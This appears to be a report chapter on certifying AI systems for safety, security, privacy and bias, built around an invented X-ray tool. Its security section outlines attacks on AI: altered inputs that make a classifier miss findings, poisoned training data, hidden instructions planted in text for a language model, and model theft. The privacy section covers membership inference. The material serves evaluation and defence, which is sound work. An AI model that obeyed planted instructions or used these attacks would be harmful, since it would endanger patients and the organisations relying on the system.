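The most direct evidence of safety comes from using a system in practice and measuring what happens to people. The best example in medical imaging is MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening. Its full results appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to two groups (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). For 52,872 women, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is the standard practice. For the other 53,043, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers.

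The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next. Some of these are cancers that the screening missed. The trial had a non-inferiority design, which tested whether the AI procedure was worse than the standard one by more than a margin fixed in advance, and found that it was not. Doctors found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even in a trial of this size, the groups differed by only about 11 cases, roughly 82 against 93.

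In the trial, screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers, against 73.8% without it, and both procedures cleared 98.5% of the women who did not have cancer. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises an earlier analysis of the same trial, which found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, while radiologists had 44% less reading to do. An interim check for harm in the first 80,033 women, described in *Augmentation or erosion*, found no decline in detection and a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both groups.

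This is much stronger evidence of safety than a score on stored images, because the researchers compared whole procedures, including the radiologists, and followed the women afterwards. However, the full results came nearly five years after the first participants joined, and developers may update their software several times in that period. The rule of three also applies to large trials. If a serious type of error had never occurred among the 53,043 women in the AI group, the researchers could conclude only that it affects fewer than about 1 in 17,700.

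### A tool that passes and makes care worse

Suppose the invented X-ray tool meets its limit of 10%, and the hospital installs it. After a few months the radiologists have seen that a scan without a flag hardly ever shows a collapsed lung, and they start to skim those scans. Among 500 new patients with a collapsed lung, the tool flags 470 as before. The radiologists now overlook the following numbers altogether:

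| Collapsed lungs overlooked (invented) | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Among the 470 scans the tool flags | 8 | 5 |
| Among the 30 scans it does not flag | 2 | 15 |
| All 500 | 10 | 20 |

The tool works as well as it did in the test, yet the number of overlooked collapsed lungs has doubled. To do no worse than before, the radiologists could overlook at most five of the 30 collapsed lungs that the tool did not flag. Skimming may also make radiologists miss more cases of conditions that the tool was never meant to find, such as pneumonia, and tests of the tool on collapsed lungs would not detect this.

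A hazard analysis should include predictable reactions, such as radiologists relaxing after months of correct results. The company could argue that its instructions told radiologists to read every scan with care, so the neglect is the hospital's fault. That may settle who pays compensation, but it does not make patients safer. Radiologists already discuss the mental shortcuts that AI may encourage, for instance in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, which concerns breast imaging.

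The program passes when assessed alone but fails when assessed together with its users, so a safety certificate has to state what it covers. A group at Japan's AI Safety Institute is examining how to assess a human-machine team. In its slides, *AI Conformity Assessment*, the group asks whether a certified organisation with a certified product necessarily delivers a trustworthy service. The invented hospital is an example of one that does not.

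A scheme could address the problem by requiring that radiologists miss no more collapsed lungs with the tool than without it. The Swedish researchers made a similar comparison. If radiologists had neglected the mammograms that the AI rated as low-risk, the cancers they missed would have tended to appear later as interval cancers. For the X-ray tool, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4% in the share of collapsed lungs missed would require about 1,140 collapsed lungs in each group, or nearly 23,000 emergency scans with the tool and as many without it. Several large hospitals could collect that many in a few months.

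## Security

Security is a system's ability to keep its required properties, including the secrecy of its data, when someone deliberately attacks it. An attacker would look for the scans that the hypothetical X-ray tool handles worst, whereas ordinary patients' scans are not chosen to make it fail. The motive could be extortion or a wish to get a relative seen sooner.

### Average results and chosen attacks

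The invented tool finds 94% of the collapsed lungs in its test. This average weights each kind of scan by how often it appeared in the test. Suppose a faint pattern makes the tool miss a collapsed lung, and the pattern occurs by chance in one scan in a billion. A test on 10,000 scans would almost certainly not include the pattern, and it would rarely harm a patient by accident. But an attacker who discovered the pattern could add it to every scan, and the tool would then miss all collapsed lungs instead of 6%. The rule of three does not help here, because it assumes that the scans in use resemble the scans in the test.

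Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, write that an attacker can usually make an image classifier misclassify an image it had classified correctly, by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice. Testers can search for such changes, but if they find none, they have shown only that their method failed to find any. Stronger attackers later broke many defences that had seemed to work.

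### Attacks specific to AI

Four kinds of attack on AI systems have little or no counterpart in ordinary software:

- **Altered inputs.** The attacker changes what the system receives, such as a scan, so that it gives a wrong answer.
- **Poisoned training data.** The attacker plants misleading examples in the data before training. Developers who use public data will probably discover this only after training, if at all, according to ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute.
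- **Hidden instructions.** The attacker places commands in a text that a language model will read, and the model follows them. The invented tool reads only images, but it would become vulnerable if the company added a language model to read referral letters.
- **Theft of the model.** The attacker copies the model's file, or sends the model many queries and trains an imitation on the answers. A stolen copy also lets the attacker rehearse other attacks in private.

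Some attacks extract personal data from a model, which breaches privacy as well as security. Ordinary attacks still work too. Someone with a stolen password for the hospital's server could reorder the queue without knowing anything about AI.

### How the Common Criteria work

The Common Criteria, an international standard also published as ISO/IEC 15408, is the best-established method of certifying the security of IT products. The EU has based its own certification scheme, the EUCC, on it. According to the Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2024), such evaluations typically cover chips, smart cards, routers and equipment for digital signatures.

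The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets out the rules of the EUCC. The applicant first defines the **target of evaluation**, the product or part of a product that the evaluators will examine. A document called the **security target** lists the security requirements that the applicant claims the product meets. The applicant can write these requirements from scratch or adopt a **protection profile**, a set of requirements for a category of products, such as smart cards, that does not depend on any one manufacturer's design. Buyers can compare two products more easily if both conform to the same profile.

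A laboratory then tests the product and searches for weaknesses. A certification body reviews the laboratory's work and decides whether to issue the certificate. Manufacturers cannot assess their own products under this scheme.

The **assurance level** indicates how thoroughly the laboratory analysed the product's vulnerabilities. The Common Criteria have five levels of this analysis. Under the EUCC, a certificate at level 1 or 2 counts as "substantial" and one at level 3, 4 or 5 as "high". For "high", the laboratory must have the expertise to judge whether the product resists state-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources.

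The level does not indicate how much the requirements cover. The company behind the invented tool could write a security target that covers passwords, encryption and software updates but not altered scans. The tool could then meet those requirements under thorough examination, earn a "high" certificate and still fail against the faint pattern. To guard against misunderstanding, the EUCC requires certificates to state their scope unambiguously, and holders may advertise the product as certified only within that scope.

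### Where the scheme fits AI badly

Much of an AI system is ordinary software and hardware, and the Common Criteria suit those parts well. An evaluator can check who has access to the model's file, how the hospital installs updates, and whether the server keeps a log. Standards bodies are also adding requirements for these parts. In June 2026 ETSI released TS 104 033, a security baseline for the computing platforms on which developers train and run models, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases standard on Securing AI computing platforms* (2026).

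The learned model fits less well, first because its requirements are harder to specify. Engineers can specify that a smart card must never release its key without the right PIN. The equivalent requirement for the X-ray tool would be that nobody can change its answer without changing what a radiologist sees in the scan, but no one can define precisely what a radiologist sees.

Changes to models also make certification difficult. EUCC certificates normally last up to five years, but the January 2025 text of the scheme's rules requires every product sold under a certificate to be "strictly identical" to the one evaluated. A retrained model is a different product, even if the company changed nothing else. The European Commission (2025) has since amended the rules on series of similar products and on how assurance carries over when a product changes (assurance continuity).

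The assurance level also depends on how much effort evaluators judge an attack would take. They have long experience with smart cards but far less with attacks on learned models. Meanwhile, AI is reducing the effort needed even for familiar attacks. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes most software as full of bugs that AI can now easily find and exploit. An assurance level can therefore come to overstate a product's security even if the product hasn't changed.

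### Certified robustness

AI researchers also use the word "certified" in a mathematical sense. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that a classifier's answer for one particular input will not change under any alteration up to a certain size. It involves no independent body or certification scheme, and usually no document.

Randomised smoothing is one way to obtain such a guarantee, and Cohen and colleagues proved the exact bound for it. The method can use any classifier as its base classifier. For each scan, a program makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, and runs the base classifier on them. The most frequent answer becomes the answer of a new, "smoothed" classifier. The noise is much larger than the alterations the method protects against, so it tends to mask them.

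If there are only two possible answers, such as "flag" and "no flag", the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change as long as the alteration is smaller than

*R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*)

The symbols mean the following:

- *R* is the certified radius. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white).
- *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise.
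- *p* is the probability that the base classifier gives the leading answer on a noisy copy, or a lower limit on that probability. It has to be above one half.
- Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

If *σ* is 0.25 and the base classifier flags 99% of the noisy copies of a scan, then *R* = 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

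The proof uses the worst base classifier that would still produce this 99%. An alteration of size *d* shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by *d*/*σ* standard deviations. For this classifier, the copies with the other answer all lie beyond a flat boundary in the direction of the shift. The share of copies with the original answer then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/*σ*). For an alteration of size 0.5, this is Φ(2.33 − 2), or about 63%, so the original answer keeps its majority. For one of size 0.6, it is about 47%, and the answer could change. Setting the share to 50% and solving for *d* gives the formula. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from *p* and *σ* alone.

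Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it by sampling. The rule of three does apply here, because the program itself draws the noise at random. If the base classifier flags all of 300 noisy copies, *p* is above 99% with 95% confidence. If it flags all of 3,000, *p* is above 99.9% with the same confidence. The radius then grows by a third, to 0.77, but the program has to classify ten times as many copies.

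More noise can also extend the radius, but it makes the images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With *σ* at 0.25, the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of the images, and on 49% it was both right and certified to a radius of 0.5. With *σ* at 1, it was right on 44%, and 12% were certified to a radius of 3.

### What the guarantee leaves out

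A guarantee with a radius of 0.58 covers changing one pixel by 148 of the 255 steps between black and white, or 100 pixels by about 15 steps each. But brightening every pixel of a million-pixel scan by one step produces a change of size 3.9, which is far outside the guarantee even though no radiologist would notice it. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise, which helps somewhat. Other researchers have adapted the method to regions of different shapes, though some have also proved limits on what smoothing can achieve, according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022).

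The guarantee also covers only whether the answer stays the same. If the smoothed classifier misses a collapsed lung, a large radius means it will still miss the collapse when the scan changes slightly. The guarantee does not protect against theft of the model, and if an attacker poisoned the training data, the classifier may give the answer the attacker wanted while the guarantee remains valid.

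A certification body could still use the method by requiring, for example, that the hypothetical tool flag, with a certified radius of 0.5 or more, at least 85% of the collapsed lungs in a test. This requirement has a defined object, a measure, a threshold and a repeatable method. However, the 85% is again an average over the test scans, and an attacker who can choose the victim will choose a patient among the other 15%.

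### Current standards for AI security

ETSI's baseline standard, EN 304 223, is the main European standard on AI security outside the set that the EU commissioned for the AI Act. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and announced it in January 2026. It has 13 principles, covering a system's life from design to disposal.

Some of the ETSI standard's requirements are easy to check. Developers who share parts of a model must publish cryptographic hashes, which reveal whether a file has changed. They must also record where public training data came from and how they obtained it, so that they can trace a poisoned source later. Others have no threshold. Developers and operators must ensure that a system is designed to "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but the standard does not specify which attacks, how strong they are or how often the system may fail. The standard recommends independent security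 testers but does not require them. ETSI acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after developers apply the controls.

A companion specification, TS 104 216, is meant to guide assessors in evaluating systems against these requirements. It was still in development in January 2026, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, an article from the British industry association techUK. Until assessors share a method, two of them could reasonably disagree about whether a system can withstand attack.

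ISO/IEC (2026) published an international standard on the same subject, ISO/IEC 27090, on 14 October 2026. It spends about a page on each of at least a dozen kinds of attack, explaining the possible consequences and how to detect and mitigate the attack. It offers guidance rather than requirements, so a company cannot sensibly claim certification against it. IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a commentary from an information-security consultancy, criticises the standard for largely ignoring accidents and threats from an organisation's own staff.

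In the EU, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity, and the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets security requirements for most products with digital elements. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system covered by both laws counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement if it meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act and its EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection the AI Act requires. The manufacturer avoids proving the same thing twice, but the declaration must still cover attacks specific to AI. The invented X-ray tool probably could not use this route, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, which have their own EU legislation. ETSI says in *A world first* (2026) that its standard can support the AI Act's cybersecurity provisions, although the Act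 is to have its own cybersecurity standard.

### Proofs about the surrounding code

Developers of ordinary software can sometimes replace tests with formal verification. They write down exactly what a program must do, or must never do, and prove mathematically that it complies. Another program checks every step of the proof. Formal verification used to take experts years, so hardly anyone used it for everyday software.

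In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem reported that the AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of varied inputs. The researchers turned these tests into formal specifications. The proofs cover every input up to a size limit, rather than only the inputs tested. While working on the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the earlier testing had missed, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026).

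EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs apply only to 239 specified entry points in the code, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Most PCs and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a similar proof for a complete x86 program. The proof is about the machine code itself, so it holds even if the compiler has bugs.

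A proof is also only as good as its specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. For the invented tool, the company could specify that no image file, however malformed, may crash the program that opens scans or let an attacker take control of it. Proving this would rule out a common way of breaking into hospital systems. It would not show that the model flags a collapsed lung, because the library only opens the file.

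A scheme owner could still find such proofs useful, because two assessors who run the same proof checker will get the same result, which is not true of most security tests. The assessors would then have to review the specification and the model themselves.

### Certified the day before a new attack

Suppose a certification body certifies the invented tool on Monday, and on Tuesday researchers publish a way of altering scans that makes the tool miss almost every collapsed lung. The tool has not changed, and nobody at the certification body made a mistake.

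Whether the certificate was wrong depends on the requirement. If the tool had to resist a specified list of attacks, Monday's certificate is still correct, although it is now much less useful. If the tool had to resist any attack by a moderately skilled person, and the new attack needs no more skill than that, the tool never conformed, because the weakness was already there on Monday and the evaluators had not found it. A mathematical guarantee would still hold. If the smoothed classifier had a certified radius of 0.58 for a scan, the new attack must either alter the scan by more than that or bypass the classifier.

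Scheme owners may prefer to test a system against a fixed list of attacks, because assessors can repeat the tests. But if the list is public, attackers can see which attacks were not tested. A requirement to resist any attack of a given difficulty is closer to what a buyer such as a hospital wants, though no finite amount of testing can prove that a system meets it. The Common Criteria combine the two approaches by having evaluators search for weaknesses with a stated level of rigour. A certificate is therefore best read as evidence that competent evaluators had tried and failed to break the system by a certain date.

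The date of an assessment matters far more for security than for safety, because once a paper describes an attack that perhaps nobody could carry out before, anyone who reads it may be able to. The EUCC therefore requires certificate holders to monitor reports of new vulnerabilities, and certification bodies to take such reports into account. The certification body can review a certificate and suspend it, normally for up to 42 days, while the holder works on a remedy. The holder must then tell its customers about the suspension and the reasons for it, except for details that would create a security risk.

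The hospital can retrain the tool on altered scans, which is the obvious remedy, but the retrained tool will differ from the one the laboratory examined and may have weaknesses of its own. Until someone reassesses it, the hospital has to choose between using the retrained tool uncertified and using the certified version, whose weakness has been published.

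## Privacy

Privacy is people's protection against others improperly collecting, using or learning information about them. For an AI system, this covers the data that developers train it on, the data that users enter, and anything the system reveals about either. A breach of privacy, unlike a breach of security, doesn't require an attacker. For example, the company behind the invented X-ray tool would violate patients' privacy if it trained the tool on scans it had no right to use, even if nobody broke into its servers.

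### Collection, storage and the trained model

A privacy certificate could mean that the company obtained its 200,000 training scans lawfully. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for processing personal data (information relating to an identified or identifiable person) and sets extra conditions for health data. An assessor can check most of this from documents, such as contracts with hospitals and notices to patients. If the company also wanted to record patients' ethnicity to look for bias, it would have to justify that separately.

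The certificate could instead mean that the company stores the scans securely, with encryption, limits on access and a date for deletion. This is mostly ordinary information security.

Finally, it could mean that the trained model does not reveal the scans. Lawful collection and secure storage do not ensure this, because the company could delete every scan after training and still sell hospitals a model from which someone can recover parts of them. A model that reveals nothing may also have been trained on scans the company had no right to use. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, issued an opinion on AI models in 2024. According to Global Relay's *EDPB opinion on AI models and use of personal data*, the opinion considers separately when a model is anonymous and what happens if its developer processed personal data unlawfully.

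### Memorisation

A model memorises a training record when it retains details of that record, rather than only patterns that many records share. Training reduces a model's errors on the training data, and the easiest way to reduce the error on an unusual record may be to fit its peculiarities. If one patient in the invented training data has both a rare implant and a collapsed lung, the tool may learn to flag the implant.

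Attackers can sometimes extract what a model has memorised. A chatbot or an image generator is an easier target than the invented tool because it can output the memorised text or picture directly. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) mentions attacks that extract data from supposedly anonymous AI models, and notes that someone can prompt a model with known facts about a person to elicit new ones.

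Such attacks are becoming easier to carry out. According to the EDPB, most documented techniques for re-identifying people need limited resources and run on ordinary hardware. Some techniques for aggregate data need more computing power, but attackers can rent it, and the EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost further. The regulators' judgement covers known attacks and doesn't measure how much any particular model reveals, so an assessor still has to test each model.

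### The membership-inference test

The usual test is membership inference, in which an attacker who already has a record, such as a patient's scan, tries to determine whether it was in the model's training data. In a simple attack, the attacker runs the model on the scan and guesses that it was in the training data if the model's error is unusually small, because models tend to do better on data they were trained on.

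A person's presence in a dataset can itself be sensitive. In the EDPB's example, someone infers that Alex belongs to a rowing club because the dataset contains only the club's members. The same inference would be far more serious with data from an HIV clinic.

The test has two results. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack correctly labels as members, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members. Suppose testers try two attacks on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members:

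| Invented attack | Members labelled "member" | Non-members labelled "member" | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| B | 10 | 0 | 50.5% |

Attack B is the greater threat, even though attack A has higher overall accuracy and B's is hardly better than a coin toss. B finds few members, but everyone it labels as a member is one. If it did equally well on all the invented training data, it would expose about 2,000 patients. A's labels are almost useless in practice. If only 1,000 of 100,000 people are members, A labels 600 of them as members, but it also labels 39,600 non-members as members.

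*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) argues for reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate (FPR), such as 0.1%. Other work had often reported results equivalent to an FPR between 3% and 40%. At an FPR of 0.1%, one attack based on the model's error identified no members of the training set. *LeakBoost* (2026) notes that reporting at a low FPR has since become the convention.

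For the invented tool, an assessor could draw 10,000 training scans at random and use the 10,000 test scans as non-members. Both sets should come from the same hospitals and years; otherwise the attack may only be detecting differences between scanners. An FPR of 0.1% means that 10 test scans are wrongly labelled as members. If the attack also labels 200 training scans correctly, its TPR is 2%, or 20 times what random guessing would achieve at that FPR. With only 10 false labels, the true FPR could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%.

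*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) objects to relying on such attacks because a model's owner can often produce evidence that training without the disputed record could have produced an equivalent model. This worked for at least 98.8% of the records in a collection of handwritten digits and 87.8% in a collection of small photographs. The objection is serious for a patient who wants to prove that the company used her scan, but it matters less for an assessor who has the company's list of training scans and only wants to know how often an attack is right.

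### Differential privacy

As in security, a failed attack doesn't show that a better one would also fail. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that covers all attacks on the trained model, including those nobody has invented yet.

Let *D* be the training data with a particular patient's record, and *D*′ the same data without it. The training procedure *M* involves chance, so the same data can produce different models. *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible models,

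Pr[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) in *S*] + *δ*

and the same holds with *D* and *D*′ exchanged. The parameter *ε* (epsilon) limits how much the record can change the probability of any outcome, and *δ* (delta) is a small allowance on top. If both are zero, the record has no influence at all, but then the model cannot learn from anybody's record. In practice, developers usually cap the influence of each record on each training step and add random noise. More noise gives a lower *ε* but a less accurate model, often with the largest loss for small groups.

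The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let *S* contain all the models that would lead the attacker to label the patient a member. If the company used her record, the probability of such a model is Pr[*M*(*D*) in *S*], which is the TPR. If the company did not, the probability is Pr[*M*(*D*′) in *S*], which is the FPR. Therefore

TPR ≤ e^*ε* × FPR + *δ*

For the invented tool, take an FPR of 0.1%, a negligible *δ* and one scan per patient:

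| *ε* | Highest possible TPR | Patients identified, out of 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | about 220 |
| 1 | 0.27% | about 540 |
| 4 | 5.5% | about 10,900 |
| 8 | 298%, so no limit | up to all of them |

Random guessing would already identify 200 patients, so *ε* = 1 is a strong guarantee. At *ε* = 8 the formula gives no useful limit. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) also gives a second limit, which comes from exchanging *D* and *D*′ and considering the cases the attacker does not label as members: TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−*ε*) × (1 − FPR − *δ*). At *ε* = 8 this limit is 99.97%. A model with such a guarantee may still resist every known attack, but the guarantee does not establish that it will.

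### What a claim of differential privacy has to state

A requirement to use differential privacy can be assessed only if it specifies *ε*, *δ* and the unit of privacy, which is whatever the neighbouring datasets *D* and *D*′ differ by. Otherwise, a company could meet it with *ε* = 100, which guarantees almost no privacy.

A procedure that publishes each record in full with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and otherwise reveals nothing, satisfies the definition with *ε* = 0 and *δ* = 0.001. It would publish about 200 of the 200,000 scans, so a sensible *δ* is far smaller than one divided by the number of records.

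According to *Centering Policy and Practice* (2024), the unit is typically an individual or a small group, but a developer can also choose a single record. If the guarantee for the invented tool is *ε* = 1 per scan, with *δ* = 0, and one patient has five scans in the training data, her guarantee is only *ε* = 5. The highest possible TPR then rises from 0.27% to about 15%.

Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for NIST, warn that two guarantees with the same *ε* are not directly comparable if they differ in *δ* or in the unit of privacy. They meant the draft as a first step towards standards and certification. NIST still saw the lack of standards as an obstacle to using differential privacy well when the final version, by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), came out in March 2025. In *We Need a Standard* (2025), experts name nine kinds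 of information that a label for differential privacy should contain, including the results of practical attacks. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) describes a concern that organisations may misuse the term "differential privacy" to imply protection that a large *ε* does not provide.

Even a complete statement can mislead. For the 2020 US census redistricting data, the Census Bureau reported *ε* = 19.61 with *δ* = 10⁻¹⁰, which on its own hardly limits an attacker. But the Bureau had converted these figures from another form of guarantee, and they greatly understate its protection. Terada and colleagues calculate that at an FPR of 1%, the original guarantee is as strong as *ε* = 4.25, which is still weak but does limit the TPR to about 70%. A scheme could avoid this problem by requiring providers to state the highest possible TPR at a given FPR, along with the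 guarantee from which they calculated it.

### GDPR certification

Articles 42 and 43 of the GDPR provide for voluntary certification by accredited bodies or data protection authorities. According to *Article 42 Certification*, a certificate lasts at most three years, can be renewed, and must be withdrawn if the holder no longer meets the requirements.

Privacy assessments normally cover a processing operation, meaning something an organisation does with personal data. The EDPB's official register, *Certification Mechanisms and Data Protection Seals and Marks*, listed 17 certification schemes in August 2026. *GDPR and Data Protection Act certifications* (2026), a map by the French data protection authority, CNIL, shows general-purpose schemes and others for cloud services, human resources and data protection officers, but none specifically for AI.

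The best-known general scheme is Europrivacy, which belongs to the European Centre for Certification and Privacy in Luxembourg. According to Europrivacy, the scheme combines core GDPR criteria with extra criteria for particular technologies, and certificate holders undergo yearly surveillance audits. The EDPB approved updated criteria in April 2026 (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *EDPB Approves First European Data Protection Seals for GDPR Compliance*). Tassone (2026) writes in *Preparing for the AI Act* that Europrivacy can certify a defined processing activity within an AI product. Her employer is a commercial partner of the scheme, but her description matches the scheme's scope in the register.

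The invented company could seek certification for training the tool on hospital scans. The assessors would examine the legal basis, the information given to patients and the security of the data. If the model still contained personal data, they would have reason to examine it too. But a hospital could not learn from a general GDPR certificate whether anyone ran a membership-inference test, or what the result was.

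The number of Europrivacy certificates is hard to establish. The Europrivacy registry shows results only for searches of at least three characters. Europrivacy's *Happy New Year 2026* (2026) reports that certification bodies delivered "many more" certificates in 2025 but gives no figure.

### ISO/IEC 27701 and 27091

ISO/IEC 27701 sets requirements for a privacy information management system, the policies, responsibilities and controls an organisation uses to handle personal data. According to DNV's *Updated version of ISO/IEC 27701 standard released*, the October 2025 edition made it a stand-alone standard, so an organisation can now obtain certification to it independently. Certification assesses the organisation's management system. An auditor could correctly find that the invented company assesses privacy risks every year and trains its staff well, even if its model had memorised some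 of the scans.

European standards bodies are trying to connect this certificate to processing operations. iTeh Standards' *prEN 17926* describes a draft that would let certifiers assess operations under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certification, alongside an audit of the management system. The draft went out for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for July 2027.

ISO/IEC 27091 comes closest to addressing the trained model itself. Its draft has a section on threats to models, including membership inference, extraction of training data and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs inputs from a model. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27091*, a commentary by the consultancy IsecT, describes the advice on countermeasures as generic. On 13 July 2026 the standard became a final draft awaiting formal approval, according to *ISO/IEC FDIS 27091*, a page from the Serbian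 standards institute (ISS). Like ISO/IEC 27090 on security, it offers guidance, so it sets no leakage limit that a model could pass or fail.

### Lawfully obtained scans that the model can partly reproduce

Suppose the invented company adds a feature that generates artificial X-rays for radiologists to practise on. The company obtained its training scans lawfully and stores them securely. A researcher then finds that the feature can produce an image showing most of a real patient's ribcage, including a rare implant.

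The model fails any requirement not to reveal training scans, even though a certificate for lawful collection would still be correct and nobody has broken into the storage. The model may also count as personal data itself, in which case every hospital that receives a copy could be receiving the patient's data.

The EDPB's 2024 opinion accepts that a model trained on personal data can be anonymous. *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment* explains that the authorities should still check for sufficient evidence that nobody can extract the data and that the model will not output it. The 2026 draft guidelines, open for comment until 30 October according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), offer a more detailed test. One criterion is that nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" inference from the data. An inference is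 specific if it concerns one identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must also be liable to affect that person's rights or interests, rely on the data being assessed, and go beyond general knowledge.

The EDPB suggests checking whether an inference relies on someone's records by repeating it on a version of the data or model made without them. Differential privacy uses the same comparison, between a dataset *D* and a dataset *D*′ that differs only in one person's records. Suppose a model trained on a patient's scan generates an image with ordinary ribs and an implant. If the model still generates the same ribs after being retrained without her scan, the ribs reveal nothing about her in particular. If the implant disappears, it came from her scan.

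Whether she is identifiable depends on who sees the image. The surgeon who fitted the implant might recognise the device, while a hospital abroad probably could not. Under the draft guidelines, the same model could therefore be personal data for one hospital and anonymous for another, and a certificate of anonymity would have to state for whom the model is anonymous. The company could instead take the EDPB's simplified approach, which ignores differences in who can identify her and may treat the model as personal data when it is not.

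An attack succeeds if it identifies even one patient out of 200,000, provided the attacker can tell with enough confidence which result is correct. A low average true positive rate (TPR) is therefore not sufficient evidence of anonymity, and assessors should test unusual scans separately.

Deleting the patient's scan from the company's servers would not change the model. A filter could block the image, but anyone with the model's file could run it without the filter. Retraining without her scan would protect her but not the next patient with an unusual implant. Retraining with differential privacy and a small *ε* would protect all the patients, but it would also add noise, so the company would have to retest how many collapsed lungs the tool misses.

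## Bias

In the assessment of AI, "bias" can mean three different things, and a system can have any one of them without the others.

Statistical bias is an error that shifts results in one direction on average. If the maker of the hypothetical X-ray tool had taken its test scans from a hospital that sees mostly large collapses, the test would overstate how many collapsed lungs the tool finds elsewhere. Testing more scans from the same hospital would not help, because a larger sample reduces only random error.

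Unequal performance means that a system works better for some groups of people than for others. The invented tool, for example, works better for group A than for group B.

Unlawful discrimination is a legal conclusion that, roughly, someone has treated people worse because of a characteristic the law protects, such as sex or race, or has put a group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. A gap in performance between groups may be lawful, for instance if no better tool exists. A hospital that sent every patient of one race to the back of the queue would discriminate even if its software were equally accurate for everybody.

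An assessor can measure statistical bias and unequal performance. Courts and regulators decide whether discrimination is unlawful, because that depends on the justification and on the country's law. An assessor therefore cannot know enough to certify "no unlawful discrimination".

### A pass that hides group B

In an invented example, a tool's overall miss rate meets a limit of 10%. The tool also meets the limit for group A, where it misses 20 of 400 cases (95% confidence interval about 3.1% to 7.6%). For group B, it misses 10 of 100 (about 4.9% to 17.6%), so the test does not show whether the tool meets the limit for that group. The overall result does not reveal this uncertainty because four-fifths of the cases come from group A.

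Even the gap between the groups is uncertain. If the tool's true miss rate were 6% in both groups, a gap of five percentage points or more would still appear in about one test in 15.

The remedy is to test more patients from group B. With 100 cases, the whole interval would lie below 10% only if the tool missed four or fewer, and with 200 it could miss up to 11. But only 1% of the scans in the invented test show a collapsed lung in a group B patient, so 200 cases would require about 20,000 emergency scans. A scheme that sets a limit for each group should also set a minimum number of cases for each, or a company could avoid finding a problem by testing too few people.

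### The impact ratio

The best-known measure of bias comes from American employment law. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who advance, and its **impact ratio** is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

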